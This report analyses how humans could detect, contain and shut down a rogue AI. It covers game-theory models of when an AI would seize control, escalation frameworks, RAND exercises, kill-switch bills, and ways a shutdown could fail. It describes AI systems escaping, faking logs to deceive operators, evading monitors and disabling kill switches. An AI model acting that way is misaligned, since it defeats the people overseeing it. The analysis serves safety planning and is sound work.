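*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this reasoning to humans and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

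Salib and Goldstein argue that each side has good reason to disable the other permanently. If humans disable the AI only temporarily, it may regroup and launch a devastating counterattack. This is a direct argument against partial strikes, but it depends on a model that treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, and assumes that attackers have the advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, where attacking is not always the better choice. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and own property, so that both sides gain more from trade than from war.

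#### How a partial strike could provoke an attack

A growing AI also has a reason to wait. Suppose an attempt to seize control has a 20% chance of success now and a 50% chance later, and the AI has an 80% chance of surviving until then. Waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of success, so it waits. Its rising power gives humans a motive to act early. By Powell's test, a 30-point increase would lead patient humans to fight at once if fighting destroyed less than about 23% of the stakes.

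Now suppose that humans make a partial strike and the AI loses some of its assets. Its chance of success if it acts immediately falls to 16%, and its chance of surviving until later falls to 30%. Waiting would give it only a 15% chance of success (0.3 × 0.5), so it does better by acting immediately.

Whether this strike has backfired depends on how the outcome is measured. The AI's best chance of seizing control has fallen from 40% to 16%, a large gain for humans. But they now face an immediate attack, and even a failed attack could do great harm. Responders who had almost finished preparing a full strike would also have to fight before they were ready.

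The choice of targets also matters. If the same strike had cut the AI's present chance of success to 10%, the AI would still have preferred to wait. A partial strike is therefore less likely to provoke an attack if it first removes whatever the AI could use for one. Preparations that the AI detects may provoke it more than a strike would, because they could lower its expected chance of survival to 30% but leave its present chance of success at 20%, giving it a clear reason to act now.

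*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the same choice for an AI that gains one unit of value in each period it keeps running. The AI values each period at 99% of the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period. Staying under human control is worth about 50 units to it, while removing that control is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the confrontation, so it confronts humans if it would lose less than about 49 units. If the risk of shutdown rises to 5%, it accepts losing up to about 82.

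But Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. That gives the AI no reason to wait for better odds, so the model probably exaggerates how soon a misaligned AI would act. All these models also assume an AI that wants lasting control and calculates its chances, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly seem to have been trying to finish or cheat on their assigned tasks.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

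In a framework published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of loss of control that call for different responses. In an accidental loss of control, no AI is working against people. For example, many trading or energy systems might drain a market or power grid by reacting to one another faster than anyone can supervise. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to the response.

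Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, installed in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings become unsafe. These devices work because the trouble stops once they separate the systems driving it, and operators can then quickly reset the breakers. Gruetzemacher adds that a compromised circuit breaker should disconnect the system by default.

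Under the framework, responders should escalate deliberately against a rogue AI, with approval from higher authorities at each step. They should keep each step in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. The measures in both approaches fall into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they restrict.

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against a rogue AI |
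|---|---|---|
| 0: at most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI designed to counter the rogue one |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, coordinated international action |
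| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve them for cases where humans were about to be completely disempowered. Circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for these measures because a false alarm could cause a catastrophe.

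#### The early window

The framework also sorts rogue AIs by capability and entrenchment. A very capable system that has just escaped is an urgent case, but it is still vulnerable because it depends on computers and networks that responders can identify and has not yet built redundancy. Gruetzemacher expects this period of vulnerability to be short.

During the early window, responders' coverage may get worse while they prepare, rather than improve as assumed in the timing calculation. If all of the system's copies are in one data centre, the data centre's operator can reach every copy today but perhaps only half of them next week. Quiet preparation would then replace a nearly complete strike with a partial one, even if the AI suspected nothing.

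The main difficulty is noticing the escape in time, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face incident. An automatic cutoff that did not require anyone to understand what was happening would be most useful at this stage, when it might reach every copy and would disrupt only one facility.

#### Neutralisation before containment ends

Containment stops a rogue AI from spreading or acting but may leave it in existence. If responders restore networks or power before neutralising it, the AI may be nearly as dangerous as before, and the shutdown will have caused disruption without solving the problem. Defenders against the Conficker worm had a similar reason to keep blocking its domain names.

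Containment meanwhile does more harm every day it continues. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains. One option in the framework is to shorten the wait by restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and checking them before they return to normal use. Governments could also leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected network and computing equipment. Replacement would offer nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher considers it unlikely unless the damage had approached the scale of an existential catastrophe.

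The framework does not cover how to detect an incident, verify that it is real, or tell at the outset whether it is an accident or an adversary. Mistaking one for the other could be harmful. If responders treated a rogue AI as an accident, they might trip a circuit breaker and soon reset it. This would show the AI one of their defences and then give back what they had taken from it.

### Escalation by steps or a strike everywhere at once

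Escalating gradually against a rogue AI means making a series of partial interventions, so each step can alert the AI to the next and leave it with the machines that are hardest to reach.

The AI can also regrow between steps. If it doubles every T days and the next step takes g days to approve, each step has to remove more than

1 − 2^(−g/T)

of its machines just to stop it from growing. With five days between steps and a doubling time of ten days, that is 29%. With a doubling time of three days, it is 68%.

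This calculation applies better to a series of raids than to Gruetzemacher's ladder, where each measure stays in force. Booter operators could open new websites after police seized their old ones, but an AI cannot reoccupy a cloud region that stays offline. Sustained measures can also slow the AI's growth elsewhere, for instance by limiting network access, but they still give it warning.

Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to require restrictions on only two or three data centres, so escalation would probably jump from one facility to broad restrictions. Against an AI with assets in many places, Class 0 measures might do little more than give a warning. Class 1 measures depend on the AI needing infrastructure that the authorities can control, which Gruetzemacher says responders must check first.

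#### Whether threats would restrain an AI

The escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where a state uses each step to show resolve while leaving its opponent a way to back down. Gruetzemacher uses it mainly to keep measures proportionate and decide who must approve them. But a response that ends in neutralisation offers the AI no way to back down. Salib and Goldstein argue that penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down, because it has nothing more to lose.

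*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* also doubts that today's threats would deter a powerful AI outside human control. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, arguing that credible containment plans, and a society able to withstand them, would discourage a takeover by making it harder to plan. Both views may be right at different times, because an AI still in normal use has much more to lose by rebelling than one that people are already trying to remove.

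Goldstein's earlier paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) identifies another obstacle to restraint. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Humans and AIs may share few such boundaries, since an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A published ladder that ends with the AI's removal gives the AI little reason to expect restraint from the other side.

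#### The case for steps

There is a strong case for acting in steps when nobody is sure what is happening, because a weak early warning can justify a small step even when a strike everywhere would be reckless. Suppose a national network shutdown would do 100 units of damage and a rogue AI would do 1,000 if nobody stopped it. Even a shutdown that was certain to work would be worth ordering only if the alarm had more than a 10% chance of being real. If isolating one data centre did one unit of damage and had a 10% chance of stopping the AI, it would be worth doing if the alarm had more than a 1% chance of being real.

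Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that the threshold for a class of measures should roughly match the damage those measures would cause. If the threshold counts only damage the AI has already done, it could delay action too long against an AI that doubles every few days. Expected damage is a better basis, although estimates of it will be less certain and easier to dispute.

Smaller steps are also easier to authorise. Class 2 measures require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level, and Gruetzemacher doubts that such evidence would arrive quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a shutdown plan must specify what to stop, who can authorise it, how other components will respond and which functions must continue by other means. Without those answers, responders could not strike everywhere, but a company can usually isolate its own machines immediately.

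An early step may give responders time to settle them. Removing 75% of the AI's machines sets it back two doubling times, or 20 days if it doubles every ten. In the earlier example, 20 days was enough to reduce the unreached share from 40% to 2.5%. The benefit is smaller if the AI uses those days to adapt, but responders also learn from the first step which of their measures work.

The argument for a simultaneous strike is strongest when the AI has already spread, doesn't know about the response, and is growing more slowly than responders' coverage of its assets. Responders can still prepare in stages if they do so quietly. They can monitor more closely, test their shutdown procedures and obtain approvals, and save the visible measures for one date. If the AI begins doing serious harm or detects the plan, they may have to act with the coverage they have.

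The choice between the two approaches matters less if governments settle most of the approvals beforehand, because climbing the ladder might then take hours instead of weeks. Gruetzemacher suggests people who run critical infrastructure may need standing instructions for a crisis in which they cannot reach their superiors. The framework also recommends preparing food supplies and backup power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the public can survive it.

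## Who would have to act together against a rogue AI

Once a rogue AI had spread beyond its developer's computers, no single company or agency could reach all of it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists six ways to stop an out-of-control AI in the United States, from the most precise to the crudest. Different organisations control these methods, and each method leaves the AI some way to survive.

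| Action | Who has to act | How the AI might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor it | Developer, company using the AI | It hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
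| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a disconnection from the internet | Telecoms companies, internet exchanges, data-centre landlords | One connection stays open |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. If the companies refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. It would probably fail against one that could move to other computers faster than officials could find it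 and issue an order.

Their main example involves a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs, so the firm doesn't know anything is wrong. The original developer can't switch the AI off because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or its hardware. Several safeguards fail together, and Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile AI would try to bring about this combination of failures, for example by deceiving or coercing the people who could stop it.

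### What the United States could do alone

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do by itself, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The paper assumes that the threat is imminent and catastrophic and that the AI can function without human maintainers. It does not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, or attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

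#### Electromagnetic pulse

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids below. Vermeer argues that this could work only if four conditions were met. The pulse would have to damage enough of the AI's equipment, but buildings shield their contents and nobody can measure the real effect without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons, roughly 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land by Vermeer's estimate. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire, even though the attack would look exactly like a first strike on them.

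Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold. The last one also means the United States could not safely use this option alone, because it would first have to convince its nuclear-armed rivals of its intentions.

#### Internet shutdown

A government might try to shut down the internet to stop the AI's copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three parts it might target, each with different owners.

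| Part of the internet | Who controls it | Why a shutdown might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Root servers, the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses |
| Routing between the largest networks | Backbone companies, most of them probably outside the United States | The AI might find routes through smaller networks |
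| Physical connections | Operators of more than 1,000 exchange points and of more than 600 submarine cables, active or planned | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

The root servers are the easiest of these for the US government to control, since nine of the 12 operators are American and the others are in friendly countries. They may also matter least to an AI, because people use website names to avoid remembering numerical addresses, which software can use directly. Disconnecting the physical links would do more, but Vermeer says it would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

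Even a successful internet shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work offline, while hospitals, banks and power companies also had to manage without the internet.

#### AI tools

The remaining option is to release software that fights the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and take up their processing power so that the rogue AI could not use it. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

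Either tool would have to be about as good at breaking into computers as the rogue AI. Vermeer suspects that a hunter/killer AI can't be both effective and safely under human control, because the restrictions that keep it safe might make it lose to an unrestricted opponent. But defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than a pulse or a shutdown, but also highly speculative. They would presumably have to be used before any internet shutdown, since they spread through the internet.

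Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should instead depend on local and national responses, coordinated with partners. Such coordination would be too slow unless the partners had planned it before the crisis. Gruetzemacher, whose framework also separates containment from removal, peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their agreement is not fully independent.

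### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has also studied how American officials might respond as a group. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played cabinet-level members of the National Security Council advising the president, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and seven of those 17 went to people who had held top posts. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

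In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

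#### Why the cause mattered so much

Participants wanted very different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent a Chinese attack elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

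Participants used "no-regret" to describe responses that made sense whatever the cause. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A no-regret response can still carry risk, because isolating only the suspect data centres would be a partial intervention and might warn a rogue AI.

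#### What participants found missing

Many participants thought existing capabilities were inadequate for such an attack, and an AI that had spread this far might be nearly impossible to stop. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. They also lacked a list of the infrastructure most at risk, a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

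Participants also wanted plans for diplomacy, shutdowns and public communication. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some participants thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

#### How much the exercises show

The exercises are better evidence about what planners would need to know than about what would happen. The scenario began with the AI already spread worldwide, so participants' pessimism about stopping it partly reflects that starting point. Nobody played China, a cloud company or the AI, any of which might have reacted in ways the group did not expect. Participants also had only two hours and did not have to live with the consequences of a shutdown. Most were analysts, many already interested in AI policy. RAND plans further runs in which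 participants may have some of the missing capabilities, which would better test whether those capabilities help.

### What has to be settled beforehand

#### Who declares an emergency

Responders can't act together if they disagree about whether an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers practise their escalation procedures regularly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reports that laws and company policies now refer to loss of control, but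 policymakers have no shared understanding of it precise enough to act on.

Companies have begun to set their own rules. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

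This rule makes a pause the default, which avoids a long argument over what is happening. If a rogue AI's copies doubled every 2.4 hours, as calculated earlier, their number would grow by about 15% in half an hour and a thousandfold during a day spent waiting for a court order.

The rule still depends on detection. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes monitoring that the company tested with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight in all ten runs. The monitoring also covers only Anthropic's own systems, so it would not detect a copy running elsewhere.

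#### Who can order a shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps against a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

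The bill requires developers to act, but they may not control every copy. The original developer in Colgan and colleagues' example could not obey such an order, and the company behind the Qwen models used in the replication experiments cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment in the UK Parliament by the Labour MP Alex Sobel with supporters from several parties, would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. If an operator refused, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

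The British government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September 2026, saying the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government also argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere, according to the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good reason not to rely on a British shutdown alone, but a weaker reason to do without one, because an international response would still need somebody with the authority to shut down data centres in Britain.

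By late November, neither California nor the federal government had enacted an emergency power of this kind. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the American proposals for leaving the triggers undefined and the controls untested. If Congress does not pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

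#### How defenders would communicate

Defenders could lose their usual communications if the AI reads or alters their messages, as hackers sometimes do during an ordinary network intrusion, or if they shut down the internet themselves. Participants in one RAND exercise pointed out that a rogue AI like the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and data network. They wanted a separate system that officials, companies and foreign partners could trust.

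Sobel's amendment would require secure channels between the minister and data-centre operators. Those channels would carry the order to shut down, but technicians would also need to tell one another which machines they had cleaned, and foreign governments would need to hear that a sudden blackout was not an attack. People would probably struggle in a crisis with a communication system they had never used, so exercises should include it.

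#### Who decides that it is safe to restore service

If one company reconnected its machines while they still held a working copy of the AI, the copy could spread to companies that had already cleaned theirs. Restoring service therefore needs as much coordination as shutting it down. Coordination would also be harder at that stage, because each company would lose money every day it stayed offline and so have a strong reason to declare itself clean.

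The amendment would require operators to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before they reopened. It leaves the details, including who would check the work, to later regulations. An outside inspector would have less reason to hurry than the operator, but would need to know what traces the AI leaves. Salt Typhoon's hack of the telephone companies suggests this could be difficult, because investigators couldn't confirm that the hackers had gone without known traces to look for.

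### Cooperation between governments

The value of each extra partner depends on how much the others already cover. Imagine that half of a rogue AI's machines are in the United States, a quarter are in allied countries, a fifth are in China and the rest are elsewhere. By the regrowth formula, removing the American machines would set the AI back by one doubling time. If the allies joined in, the delay would be two doubling times, and if China did too, the delay would be about 4.3. Removing the fifth in China would add more delay than removing all the American and allied machines, provided that the others had also acted.

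Participants in all four RAND exercises considered international cooperation, including with China, vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a private back channel so that both governments would already understand the risk and know whom to contact when a crisis began. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. These aims conflict somewhat, since military preparations could make China less willing to cooperate.

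A back channel would also help with attribution. If an AI attacked both countries, each could give the other evidence that it was not responsible. But a government could blame a rogue AI for its own attack, so the other side would need technical evidence it could check. Neither country is likely to share such evidence readily, because it may reveal weaknesses in its own networks.

The registries that joined the effort against Conficker are a modest precedent, but they only had to block some domain names and gave up little by doing so. Countries would give up far more by shutting down data centres, and the ones that would have to cooperate are military rivals.

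Existing arrangements for sharing information follow alliances. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October 2026 the British government put forward commitments to restrict international information sharing under its cybersecurity bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Because this list excludes China, Britain would need another way to send it warnings.

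Another approach would require fewer people to act. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. Withholding the authorisation could stop a rogue AI without a search of every building. But all countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to build in the mechanism, and chips already in use would presumably lack it.

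### Objections to shutdown powers

#### Abuse

A government that can shut down an AI system in an emergency might use that power against a company it dislikes, or to silence critics who rely on the system. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a clause the British government introduced in October would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Participants in two of RAND's exercises also raised concerns about security and civil rights when discussing putting shutdown switches in many connected products.

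Sobel's amendment includes some protection against this. The minister would have to explain a shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. If officials had closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation. These checks come after the shutdown because a court hearing beforehand could take too long.

Governments may also stretch other laws if they have no dedicated one. The American bill's sponsors say in a press release from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two of Anthropic's models. A law with defined triggers and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than an export law used this way, though much would depend on the definitions. The bill's "loss-of-control scenario"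 involves a risky action that the developer did not intend, according to a news report on the website of Ted Lieu's office. That description alone would fit several of the 2026 test incidents.

#### A new target

A system that can switch off data centres would attract anyone who wanted to switch them off, including hostile states. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A rogue AI might prefer to disable the switch, and Semafor reports that models have already tried to do so. Colgan and colleagues warn that it could also take over the computers that carry the shutdown order.

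Designers can reduce these dangers, but reducing one may increase the other. If a shutdown needs approval from several people in different places, an attacker will find it harder to trigger but easier to block. Some participants in RAND's exercises suggested building switches physically into machines so that the switches would be harder to disable remotely. Somebody would then have to visit each machine, which could take days.

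#### False alarms

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that even a brief mistaken shutdown could disrupt everyday work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Consider an invented monitoring system that detects 90% of real emergencies but also gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If a real emergency begins on one day in 10,000, the system will give about 100 false alarms for every real one. The odds that an emergency is real after k independent systems have all raised the alarm are

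(1/9,999) × 90^k,

where 90 is the ratio of the two detection rates. One alarm has about a 0.9% chance of being real, while two together have about a 45% chance. In the earlier example, isolating a data centre was worthwhile above 1% and shutting down a national network above 10%. A single alarm would therefore justify neither, while two would justify both.

A second opinion would be very valuable, but only if it relied on different information. A government that checked a company's alarm by reading the company's logs would learn little, since the AI might have falsified them. The AI could also set off false alarms until people stopped believing them.

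The harm from a false alarm also depends on who pauses what. OpenAI can accept a 30-minute rule because a mistaken pause mostly interrupts its own agents. A data-centre operator who shuts down at a minister's request may interrupt a hospital's records and a bank's payments, so the operator may hesitate for fear of being sued. Promising compensation and legal protection in advance would give the operator less reason to wait.
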